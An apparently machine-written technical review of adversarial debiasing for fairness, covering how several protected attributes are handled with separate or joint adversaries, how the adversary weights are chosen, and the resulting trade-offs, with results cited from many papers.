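# Adversarial debiasing for several protected attributes: weighting the adversaries and keeping training stable

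## Adversarial debiasing with one protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its output, or the internal features behind the output, carries as little information as possible about a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. This model is called the predictor, and its task might be to estimate whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. During training, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the predictor's output or features. Accurate predictions mean that the attribute can still be inferred, so the training procedure adjusts the predictor to make the adversary less accurate. After training, developers discard the adversary and deploy only the predictor.

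Each person has a sex, an age and an ethnicity, so developers often want to protect several attributes together. This usually means training several adversaries and deciding how much weight to give each. The basic components are the same as in the case of one attribute and one adversary.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Dropping the column that holds the protected attribute leaves redundant encodings in real data, meaning other features from which one can predict the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this "fairness through unawareness" for that reason. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) repeats the standard example of the American ZIP code, which correlates with ethnicity. Statisticians know the same effect in regression as omitted variable bias. *An algorithm for removing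 sensitive information* (2017) explains that the omitted variable still influences the model through whatever correlates with it.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) tests the method on a toy example. The protected attribute r is set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, and a hidden quantity equals r plus noise. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden quantity, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement is above zero. Ordinary logistic regression gives a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, which depends heavily on r. Deleting r from the inputs does not remove the dependence, because u is itself higher on average when r is 1. Training with an adversary changes the score to roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The model now uses r to subtract from u the part that came from r, and the difference u − r has the same distribution in both groups.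 If u were the only input, the score could become independent of r only by ignoring u as well.

### One training step

The usual method comes from domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture to work on another, so they used an adversary that guessed which collection a picture came from. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, had the adversary guess a protected attribute instead.

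The predictor consists of an encoder, which turns the input into an internal vector called the representation Z, and a head, which turns Z into a prediction Ŷ of the true label Y. The adversary takes Z, or in some designs only Ŷ, as input and predicts the protected attribute A. Each has a loss, a number that grows with its errors, written L_Y for the predictor and L_A for the adversary.

1. A batch of examples passes forward through the encoder, the head and the adversary, which gives the two losses.
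2. Backpropagation computes the gradient of L_A with respect to the adversary's own weights, that is, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest. The adversary's weights move the opposite way, so its next guesses improve.
3. The same gradient travels on towards the encoder. Left alone, it would change the encoder so that Z revealed the attribute more clearly. A gradient reversal layer between Z and the adversary, which does nothing on the forward pass, multiplies it by −λ.
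4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the ordinary gradient of L_Y and takes its step. The head uses the gradient of L_Y alone.

With a learning rate μ (the step size), the encoder's weights θ_E change by

θ_E ← θ_E − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ_E − λ ∂L_A/∂θ_E).

The procedure aims to reach an equilibrium of L_Y − λL_A, where neither the predictor nor the adversary can improve by slightly changing its own parameters.

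Gradient reversal trains the adversary to predict the attribute correctly and trains only the encoder to make that prediction worse. Raff and Sylvester point out that if the whole network, attribute branch included, were trained to get the attribute wrong, it could learn to identify the attribute very well and then flip the answer near its last layer. Z would then still be full of the information that training was meant to remove.

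### Two conventions for the weight

The number λ is the adversary weight, and papers attach it in two different places. Ganin and Lempitsky put it only on the reversed gradient, so the adversary learns at the full rate μ whatever λ is. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer treatment of the same idea, writes the general method with λ on the whole adversary loss. The adversary's weights θ_A then follow

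θ_A ← θ_A − μλ ∂L_A/∂θ_A,

and its learning slows down or speeds up with λ. Take μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. The encoder feels the same push in both versions, but the adversary learns at a rate of 0.01 in the first and 0.001 in the second. At λ = 0 the first version still has a working adversary that reports how much of the attribute is visible, while in the second the adversary never learns anything.

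Because of this difference, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* departs from its own formula in its deep-network experiments. There λ rises gradually from 0 towards 1 for the encoder only, and the adversary keeps a fixed weight of 1 so that it trains as fast as the label predictor. Raff and Sylvester weight the whole loss, with λ = 100 and a plain change of sign. Their optimiser, Adam, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor on the adversary's own gradient largely cancels, which would not happen with plain gradient descent. Values of λ from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing the convention and optimiser each paper used.

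### Three fairness criteria and what the adversary reads

"Not depending on sex" can mean several things. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute, so a bank approves the same share of men and of women. Equalised odds requires independence among people with the same true label, so the bank approves men and women at the same rate among those who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. Equality of opportunity requires this only among people with the favourable label, here those who would repay.

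| Criterion | Condition on the prediction Ŷ | What the adversary reads |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independent of A | Ŷ |
| Equalised odds | Independent of A given Y | Ŷ and the true label Y |
| Equality of opportunity | Independent of A among people with Y = 1 | Ŷ, for training examples with Y = 1 only |

The scheme in the last column, from Zhang and colleagues, gives the adversary the true label Y as well as Ŷ. The adversary learns whatever Y alone reveals about A, which the predictor cannot change. Ŷ can lower the adversary's loss further only if it carries information about A beyond what Y gives, so training removes only that extra information. Ŷ here is the predictor's probability rather than its final yes or no, because gradients cannot pass through a hard decision. An adversary on the representation takes Z as input instead of Ŷ.

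Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it allows a lender to pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, provided the percentages match. They also object that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the true label correlates with the attribute, which equalised odds never does. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) recall, in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, that this second problem puts a lower bound on error. If both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, each group's error rate is at least the difference between that rate and the group's share of positive labels, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the two shares. In the census test data that Zhang and colleagues used, 30% of men and 11% of women earn above the threshold, so under demographic parity the error rates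 for men and women sum to at least 19 percentage points.

### Leakage and outcome disparity

Leakage is how well someone can recover the protected attribute from a representation or an output. It gets confused with outcome disparity, which is a difference between groups in decisions or error rates. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Cerrato and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "invariant representations" and "fair allocation".

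If Z leaks nothing about the attribute, meaning it has the same distribution in every group, and the head has no other access to the attribute, the predictions satisfy demographic parity. If Z instead has the same distribution in every group within each true label, the predictions satisfy equalised odds. The converse fails because approval rates can be equal at one threshold even when Z plainly reveals the attribute.

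Parikh and colleagues measured what happens when the target and the criterion do not match. They removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them in the Adult census data, then hid the attribute with a flow-based method, which removed information more reliably than the alternatives. They scored leakage by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Hiding the attribute overall cut leakage from 0.93 to 0.58 and the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the AUROC on the income task from 0.89 to 0.79. Hiding the attribute within each label gave an equalised odds gap of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.86 on the income task. Its leakage was slightly higher, at 0.62, so a developer who compared leakage alone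 would have preferred the first model.

Balanced data soften the conflict. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) argues that when labels and attribute values appear equally often, a classifier without leakage meets all three criteria, but balance alone does not quite guarantee this. A classifier that is right about every man and wrong about every woman gives half of each group a positive prediction. Sex cannot be inferred from its output, yet it finds all of the qualified men and none of the qualified women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case from chest X-rays. After a linear method was used to erase the presence of a chest tube from the representation, an attack on the full set of patients did worse than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but the tube remained detectable among patients who shared a diagnosis.

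The training adversary's failure to predict a protected attribute is a poor measure of how much information about it leaks. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) trained a film and music recommender against an adversary that predicted gender. They then froze the recommender and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representation. On the film data, the attacker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for women and for men) was 0.57, compared with 0.71 without debiasing and 0.50 for guessing. At every λ they tried, the attacker recovered more than the training adversary had. Cerrato and colleagues argue that a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions and unlimited numerical precision loses no information about the attribute, so training can only make it harder to extract.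 This may explain why some information remains after debiasing.

### The update of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell

Zhang and colleagues place the adversary on the predictor's output and change the predictor's step. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves against

g − proj_h(g) − αh, where proj_h(g) = (g·h / ‖h‖²) h.

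The first term trains the model on its task as usual. The second removes the component of g along h, so that what remains is perpendicular to h and, for a small step, leaves the adversary's loss unchanged. The third term raises that loss by about α‖h‖² times the step size. Without the projection, the step would lower the adversary's loss whenever g·h exceeds α‖h‖². The projection is applied unconditionally, so it also removes the component along h when that component would have raised the adversary's loss. With several adversaries there are several directions h, and removing the component along one of them is no longer enough.

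The weight α applies only to the predictor's updates, like λ in Ganin and Lempitsky, and doesn't scale the adversary's own updates. The method remains in use. Fairlearn, an open-source library, implements it for demographic parity and equalised odds, as described in its *Adversarial Mitigation* guide. Its classifier has a default α of 1.0 and a separate Adam optimiser for each network.

The paper's guarantee has two parts. First, the adversary ends training no better off than if it had ignored Ŷ, provided that its loss is smooth, convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's weights, that the predictor can give everyone the same output, and that both networks converge. Second, if the adversary is optimal and still predicts A no better than it could from the group frequencies alone, then Ŷ is independent of A, because any dependence would let an optimal adversary do better. For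 equalised odds, the comparison is with a prediction that also uses Y.

The theoretical guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks rarely satisfy the convexity conditions, and that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory or practice. The guarantees also mean little if the adversary is weak. If a linear adversary fails to predict the protected attribute, for example, that shows only that no linear relationship is left.

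### The Adult experiment

The main test used the Adult dataset of census records, with sex as the protected attribute, and aimed for equalised odds. The predictor was a logistic regression, and α grew during training because the first attempts drifted towards demographic parity. Accuracy was 86.0% without debiasing and 84.5% with it.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
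| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gap in false positives shrank from almost 7 points to about half a point, and the gap in false negatives shrank from about 8 points to about 1. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant. The 2018 result comes from a small model and one binary attribute, with one training run with debiasing and one without, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

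The counts behind the table show that the debiased model reached this equality by missing 222 more high-earning men than before and wrongly placing 193 more women in the high bracket. High-earning women gained almost nothing, since the model missed 263 of them instead of 265. The share of people predicted to earn above the threshold still differed by 10 percentage points between men and women, down from 17. Equalised odds permits this gap because the true shares differ as well.

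## Extending the objective: separate adversaries or one joint adversary

A developer who wants to protect sex, age and location together can extend the single-attribute objective in two main ways. They can train a separate adversary for each attribute and add up the weighted losses, or train one joint adversary to predict the whole combination, for example that a reviewer is a woman over 45 who lives in Denmark. The two designs penalise different information, and a model can still reveal something about the combination even when every separate adversary fails to predict its attribute.

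### One adversary per attribute

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, give each of K attributes A_1, …, A_K its own adversary, with its own loss L_k and its own weight λ_k. The encoder and head minimise

L_Y − λ_1 L_1 − λ_2 L_2 − … − λ_K L_K,

while each adversary minimises its own loss. With gradient reversal, the encoder now adds K reversed gradients to the task gradient, each scaled by its own λ_k, and the adversaries affect one another only through the encoder they share. A single adversary network with one output per attribute belongs to the same design, because its loss is still a sum of K separate losses.

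Li and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the star rating of an online review, with 10,000 reviews from each of five countries. They set every λ_k to 0.001 and hid the reviewer's age group, sex and country. The rating task's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 40.2% with all three adversaries and 40.1% with none.

| Accuracy at predicting | Always guessing the largest group | No adversary | Adversary for this attribute only | All three adversaries |
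|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 57.8% | 65.3% | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| Sex | 62.3% | 66.9% | 62.9% | 62.5% |
| Country | 20.0% | 53.4% | 22.1% | 28.1% |

Training with three adversaries at once hid age and sex about as well as training with a single adversary for each, but country became easier to predict than when its adversary was the only one. Li and colleagues measured leakage with the adversaries from training rather than with newly trained attackers, so the true leakage is probably higher.

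### One adversary for the combination

A joint adversary has one output for each combination of attribute values, so two binary attributes need four outputs. The predictor minimises L_Y − λL_joint, with a single weight λ. AIF360, an open-source fairness library, uses this design when a developer names several attributes, and by default it includes every protected attribute in the dataset. Its loss weight, 0.1 by default, applies to the whole combination, so developers cannot protect race more strongly than sex.

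Mutual information makes it possible to compare the two designs. I(Z;A), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. An adversary that predicts A from Z as well as possible has an average loss of H(A) − I(Z;A), where H(A) is the entropy of A, meaning the uncertainty about A before anyone sees Z. The encoder cannot change H(A), so it can raise the adversary's loss only by lowering I(Z;A). With optimal adversaries and up to a constant, the predictor therefore minimises one of these:

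- separate adversaries: L_Y + Σ_k λ_k I(Z;A_k)
- joint adversary: L_Y + λ I(Z;A_1, …, A_K)

If the joint term reaches zero, Z is independent of the full combination of attributes, and therefore of each attribute and every smaller combination. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) derive this implication from the law of total probability in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. The reverse does not hold, so separate adversaries can guarantee only that Z is independent of each attribute alone. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves the same asymmetry for quasi-convex fairness measures, for which a merged group never scores worse than the worst of its parts. That result also covers models that meet a fairness limit without being perfectly fair.

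### A combination that separate adversaries miss

Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let Z be A xor B, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. If Z is 0, the pair is equally likely to be (0,0) or (1,1), so A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true if Z is 1, and it is true of B as well. Separate adversaries that predict A and B from Z therefore can't beat 50% accuracy, however large they are.

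Without Z, a joint adversary has four equally likely pairs (A, B) to choose from. Z rules out two of them, which raises the adversary's accuracy from 25% to 50% and lowers its loss from two bits to one. I(Z;A) and I(Z;B) are both 0, but I(Z;A,B) is 1 bit, all the information that Z contains.

Raising the weights on the separate adversaries does not help, because the best output for each is 50% whatever the value of Z. Once they have learned this, they pass a gradient of zero back to the encoder. If A xor B is useful for the main task, the objective does not penalize the encoder for keeping it.

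Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example of the same pattern with people in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Race and sex are independent and evenly split, and a classifier gives a positive decision only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race receive a positive decision, but black women and white men never do. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

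### Correlated attributes and double counting

When attributes are correlated, separate adversaries can instead penalise the same information more than once. For two attributes, the difference between the separate penalties and the joint one is

I(Z;A) + I(Z;B) − I(Z;A,B) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|Z).

This follows from the chain rule, I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B|A), which reduces the left-hand side to I(Z;B) − I(Z;B|A). The chain rule also splits the information that A and Z together give about B in two ways, so I(Z;B) + I(A;B|Z) = I(A;B) + I(Z;B|A), which rearranges to give the right-hand side. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, use the equivalent identity for any number of attributes.

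The extreme case is A = B, as when a dataset records the same attribute in two columns. The right-hand side is then H(A) − H(A|Z), which equals I(Z;A), so the objective counts all the information Z carries about A twice. Two adversaries with weights λ_A and λ_B act like one adversary with weight λ_A + λ_B.

Partial correlation has a milder effect. Suppose A is a fair coin flip, B agrees with A 90% of the time, and Z reveals A completely. Then I(Z;A) is 1 bit and I(Z;B) is 0.53 bits, but I(Z;A,B) is only 1 bit. With equal weights, the separate design penalises this Z about one and a half times as heavily as the joint design. An attribute that correlates with others therefore receives extra protection from their adversaries, even when all the weights are equal.

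Some systems train several adversaries against the same attribute. This differs from the separate design, although the formula looks similar. The extra adversaries make it harder for the encoder to keep information about the attribute that any one of them would miss. If all of them were optimal, this would be an instance of the A = B case, and adding adversaries would only raise the total weight on I(Z;A). They don't protect a second attribute or a combination of attributes.

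In the xor example, the difference between the separate and joint penalties has the opposite sign. A and B are independent, so I(A;B) = 0, but anyone who knows Z can work out one from the other, so I(A;B|Z) = 1 and the separate penalties add up to one bit less than the joint one. The two totals are equal when the attributes are independent both overall and given Z. Molina and Loiseau prove a related result under the same two conditions, with the model's prediction in place of Z. They measure the outcome disparity between two groups by the logarithm of the ratio of their prediction rates. Under these conditions, the largest disparity between intersectional groups is at most the sum of the largest disparities for each attribute. They add that real data almost never satisfy the conditions.

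### The cost of many small groups

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, distinguish three ways of dividing people by several attributes.

| Type of group | Definition | Example | Number for 2 binary attributes | For 4 | For k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One value of one attribute | Women | 4 | 8 | 2k |
| Intersectional | One value of every attribute | White women | 4 | 16 | 2^k |
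| Gerrymandering | Any fixed values for some or all attributes | Women; white women | 8 | 80 | 3^k − 1 |

Separate adversaries cover the independent groups, while a joint adversary covers the intersectional groups and, through them, the gerrymandering groups. Each gerrymandering group is a union of intersectional groups, so its rate of positive decisions is a weighted average of theirs and cannot be further from the overall rate than the furthest of those rates.

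A joint adversary needs enough people in each combination of attributes. Molina and Loiseau note that discrimination law typically covers 10 to 20 attributes. Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 intersectional groups, and twenty produce more than a million. Even with 2.46 million records from the 1990 US census, some combinations of group and prediction had no members, so Molina and Loiseau had to work with sets of eight attributes. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) argues more generally that dividing people into such small groups gives up the statistical power that made group comparisons attractive.

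Kearns and colleagues are less worried about sample size, because the data needed to estimate 2^d group averages to a fixed error grows only in proportion to d. Their method also weights each group's disparity by its size. Molina and Loiseau object that this leaves minorities unprotected, because a very small group can face a very large disparity and barely affect the total.

An ordinary joint adversary has the same weakness. Its loss is an average over people, so a group's influence depends on its size. If Z reveals only whether someone belongs to a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, the mutual information is about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for revealing an evenly split attribute such as sex. A weight that hides sex well may therefore do almost nothing to hide membership in the small group, even though the joint objective nominally covers it.

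Two fairness measures can rank the same methods differently, as a comparison in *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's method uses no adversary. It penalises the mutual information between the predictions and the combined attributes, estimated by counting within each training batch. The paper compares it, on the Adult census data with 20 groups, with a method that penalises each group's distance from the overall rate of positive predictions. At one setting, the mutual-information method had slightly lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), but its distances summed over all groups were more than twice as large (0.191 against 0.081). This may be partly because mutual information weights groups by size and the summed distance does not. The mutual-information method was also much more accurate, at 79% against 60%.

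Counting also requires every batch to contain people from every group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, women labelled not chubby outnumber women labelled chubby by hundreds to one. Monnier and colleagues got weaker results on Adult for equality of opportunity, which uses only people with a positive label, and the problem was worst for non-white groups.

There are compromises between the two designs. Molina and Loiseau estimate disparities by merging attributes into blocks, as long as every combination within a block still has data. A developer could group adversaries the same way, for instance with one joint adversary for sex and race and a separate one for disability. Another option is to give the adversary for B the true value of A as an extra input. Its optimal penalty is then I(Z;B|A). By the chain rule, adding I(Z;A) from the adversary for A, with the same weight, gives the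 full joint penalty without an output for every combination. In the xor example, the adversary for B could then predict B perfectly. However, it would still have few examples to learn from in the rarest groups.

### A comparison on CelebA

*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (Nicollier, Pic and colleagues, 2026) compares separate and joint treatment of protected attributes within one method. The method uses no adversary, so the instability of adversarial training does not affect the comparison. Its training objective pushes each group's representations towards the same target distribution, which is uniform over the surface of a sphere. If every group matches the target exactly, the representation is independent of group membership.

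The protected attributes were the CelebA labels Male and Young. After training, a logistic regression predicted a third label, Attractive, from the frozen encoder's features. The gaps below are equalised-odds gaps, which measure outcome disparity, not leakage. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Groups matched in training | Accuracy | Gap for Male | Gap for Young | Gap across the four combinations |
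|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 31.2 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| Male only | 75.9 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Male and Young separately, equal weights | 77.7 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Male and Young jointly | 75.2 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 |

Joint matching left a gap of 12.8% across the four combinations, compared with 22.9% for separate matching, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Matching on Male alone left a similar gap of 13.0%, and the difference from joint matching is well within the variation between runs. Compared with matching on Male alone, joint matching left a smaller gap for Young but a gap about twice as large for Male.

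The separate version probably could have done better. It reduced the gap for Male only from 31.2% to 26.1%, although the same method reached 6.4% when Male was the only attribute. Nicollier and colleagues set the two weights equal without tuning them, and they acknowledge that tuning might have improved the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that equal weights can fail badly, but weaker evidence that the joint design beats a well-tuned separate one. Even with perfect tuning, the separate version would have no guarantee for combinations of attributes.

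Nicollier and colleagues also had to handle small groups. Their method skips any group with fewer than two examples in a batch, and they add a term that matches the whole batch to the target because estimates from small groups are noisy. In a synthetic image-retrieval test with only two distinct items per group, performance was 7.5% without this term and 90.7% with it, in single runs at the same overall strength.

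### Filters that users can switch on and off

Both designs fix the set of protected attributes before training. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, wanted to let each user of a recommender system choose which attributes it ignores. They imagine a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies", with similar options for other attributes. Training a separate model for every combination of K attributes would require 2^K models.

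Instead, they train one small network f_k per attribute, called a filter, which takes the user's representation and returns a version meant to hide attribute k. For a chosen set S of attributes, the system averages the filtered versions:

Z_S = (1/|S|) Σ_{k∈S} f_k(Z).

The adversaries for the attributes in S take this average as input, and the predictor minimises L_Y − λ Σ_{k∈S} L_k. S is chosen at every training step by flipping a coin for each attribute. After training, the K filters can produce a representation for any subset of attributes the user chooses.

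Training the adversaries on the average matters because a filter that removes only gender may leave age visible, and vice versa, so averaging two filters trained in isolation could bring both attributes back. Training on random sets trains the filters to work together.

Bose and Hamilton trained new attackers to measure leakage. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, they applied the filters for gender, age and occupation together. The attackers' AUROC for gender fell from 0.71 to 0.51, close to chance, and their scores for age and occupation fell slightly below the score from always guessing the largest group. The typical error in predicted ratings rose about 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01.

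In the Reddit data, the ten protected attributes recorded whether a user had commented in each of ten communities. Bose and Hamilton left 10% of the attribute combinations out of training, and the attackers' AUROC was only 0.025 worse on these than on the others. The filters hid the Reddit attributes less well than models trained for one attribute at a time, but they hid the MovieLens attributes better than such models did.

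The filters worked poorly on Freebase, a database of facts about people and things, where the protected attributes were entity types. Attackers could still predict these types with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81, down from 0.97 or more, and the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. The entity types were probably too closely related to the task for the filters to remove them without substantially hurting performance.

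In theory, the filters, like separate adversaries, can guarantee that Z_S is independent of each chosen attribute alone. Bose and Hamilton acknowledge that this guarantee does not necessarily extend to subgroups. All the adversaries share one weight, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments, so users can switch protection on or off but cannot adjust its strength.

### Missing labels and separate datasets

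Adversaries need to know the true attribute values of the people they learn from, and many datasets don't record them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, let the predictor and the adversary learn from different data. The predictor uses a dataset D_main with task labels, the adversary uses a dataset D_adv with attribute labels, and the two may overlap or have nothing in common. The predictor minimises

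Σ_{i∈D_main} L_Y(i) − λ Σ_{j∈D_adv} L_A(j).

Examples from both datasets pass through the same encoder, so hiding the attribute in D_adv should also hide it in D_main if the datasets are similar enough.

Han and colleagues first tested this on 100,000 tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment and the protected attribute was whether the tweet resembled African American or Standard American English. They deleted the attribute labels from part of the data and measured the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. With labels on only 10% of the tweets, the trade-off between accuracy and this gap was almost the same as with labels on all of them. With 1%, training still reduced the gap but lost more accuracy. They had to tune λ again for each amount of labelled data, probably because a smaller D_adv contributes fewer terms to the second sum, which weakens the debiasing effect of the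 same λ.

In a second test, on hate speech with the author's age as the protected attribute, even 0.1% of the labels worked nearly as well as the full set. That is about 31 tweets, which seems too few for an adversary to learn much about age, so the trade-off on this dataset may depend little on the adversary.

Han and colleagues also debiased the sentiment model using race labels from another domain, the hate-speech tweets. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than with 1% of the original labels, but some models still halved the gap with little loss of accuracy.

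These experiments protected one attribute at a time, but the formula extends directly to separate adversaries, each with its own dataset D_k and weight λ_k. A joint adversary needs every attribute recorded for the same person, which can exclude a lot of data. About 31,000 training tweets in the hate-speech dataset have an age label, but Subramanian and colleagues kept only 23,000 when they required age, gender, race and location together. If one dataset records only sex and another only race, a joint adversary cannot be trained, and no adversary can detect a pattern like the xor example in either dataset.

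## How the weights set the balance between the task and each attribute

With separate adversaries, the encoder minimises the task loss plus Σ_k λ_k I(Z;A_k), as long as every adversary predicts its attribute as well as Z allows. If the other terms stay fixed, λ_k is therefore the most that the task loss can rise per unit of information removed about attribute k without increasing the total. How much information a given λ_k removes depends on the scale of each loss, how much information about the attribute there is to remove, and how strongly the attribute correlates with the task.

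### The weight as an exchange rate

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) shows that with a cross-entropy loss, the task loss of an optimal head is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. Task loss and leakage therefore have the same unit.

Suppose a small change to the encoder removes an amount δ of information about A_k, raises the task loss by cδ and does not change the information about the other attributes. The objective falls if c is less than λ_k. Training therefore keeps removing information about A_k until removing more would raise the task loss by λ_k per unit. The unit is the nat (1.44 bits) because training software uses natural logarithms. A balanced binary attribute carries ln 2 = 0.693 nats.

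A weight of 1 counts one nat of task loss the same as one nat of leakage, but it may remove very little leakage. Zhao and colleagues work out the two extremes for a binary task and a binary attribute that the input determines completely. An encoder that keeps everything needed for the task must leak at least I(A;Y), the information the label itself carries about the attribute. If the encoder leaks nothing, the task loss is at least Δ·H(A), where Δ is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive labels.

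In the Adult test data, 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners. If we assume for simplicity that half of the people are men, keeping all the task information leaks 0.029 nats about sex, while removing all information about sex raises the task loss by 0.132 nats. Full removal is therefore worse than full retention at λ = 1, and becomes better only when λ exceeds 0.132/0.029, or about 4.6.

These calculations assume an optimal adversary. If the adversary's loss is ε above the optimum, the encoder's penalty is only λ(I(Z;A) − ε), and the encoder can reduce it by making the information harder for this adversary to find. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests giving the adversary extra training for this reason. With an optimal adversary, the penalty also protects against later attackers. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for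 Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves that if H* nats of uncertainty about a binary attribute remain, every attacker's error rate is at least of the order of H*/log(1/H*).

Subtracting the adversary's loss from that of an adversary that ignores Z also gives a rough estimate of leakage in nats. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. With λ = 0.1, the gender adversary on one model ended with a loss of 0.666, compared with 0.692 at chance, so it was extracting about 0.026 nats. With λ = 1, adversaries ended within 0.005 nats of chance. Both estimates are lower bounds on leakage, since a better adversary might have found more.

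### Why a small change of weight can cause a jump

The Pareto front is the set of models for which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A weighted sum can miss some of these models no matter which weights a developer tries. The three models below are an invented example with one attribute, and all three are on the front.

| Model | Task loss | Leakage | Total at λ = 0.55 | Total at λ = 0.60 |
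|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.540 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.550 |
| Private | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.528 | 0.530 |

The accurate model has the lowest total at λ = 0.55 and the private model has the lowest at λ = 0.60, so this small increase in λ cuts leakage from 0.40 to 0.05 and raises the task loss from 0.30 to 0.50. No λ selects the middle model, because its total is lower than the accurate model's only when λ is above 0.67 and lower than the private model's only when λ is below 0.50. On a graph of task loss against leakage, the middle model lies above the straight line between the other two, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line.

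Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all methods that add fairness during training minimise a weighted sum and so have this limit. They also warn that evenly spaced weights tend to produce clumps of similar models, so they space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a small example with three Pareto-optimal decision rules, in which the weighted sum finds two but misses the one with the highest value.

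According to *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' losses can get arbitrarily close to every point on their Pareto front if all the losses are convex in the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex. Neural networks don't meet these conditions.

Another option is to choose between two encoders at random for each person. Zhao and colleagues prove that the achievable pairs of task information and leakage form a convex set if this is allowed. Mixing the accurate and private models half and half would give a task loss of 0.40 and leakage of 0.225, which is better than the middle model. However, no value of λ would single out that mixture, because the accurate and private models tie only at a weight of about 0.57, where every mixture of them ties as well.

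Wei and Niethammer recommend the Chebyshev method, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum. A shortfall is the distance between a loss and the lowest value it can reach when minimised alone. Those lowest values are 0.30 for the task and 0.05 for leakage. With a weight of 2 on the task and 1 on leakage, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 for the accurate model, 0.40 for the private model and 0.20 for the middle model, so the method selects the middle model. Whatever the shape of the front, each point on it can be reached with some setting of the Chebyshev weights, although some settings may also return models that are not on the front.

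With several attributes, the front is a surface, and a jump can change the leakage of all of them at once. If the private model in the table also hid age, a slightly higher weight on sex would suddenly reduce the leakage of age, even with the weight on age unchanged.

### Why equal weights do not give equal protection

Equal weights treat one unit of each adversary's loss the same, even though those units can differ enormously. The table gives the loss of an adversary that ignores Z and guesses from the group shares or the average age. The adversary's loss can fall by at most this amount, so this is also the most that the attribute can add to the encoder's penalty before multiplication by λ.

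| Attribute | Adversary's loss | Value without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of equal size | Cross-entropy | 0.693 |
| Two groups, 28% and 72% | Cross-entropy | 0.596 |
| Three groups of equal size | Cross-entropy | 1.099 |
| Twenty-one groups of equal size | Cross-entropy | 3.045 |
| Age, standard deviation 12.9 years, divided by 60 | Squared error | 0.046 |
| Age, standard deviation 8.4 years, divided by 120 | Squared error | 0.005 |

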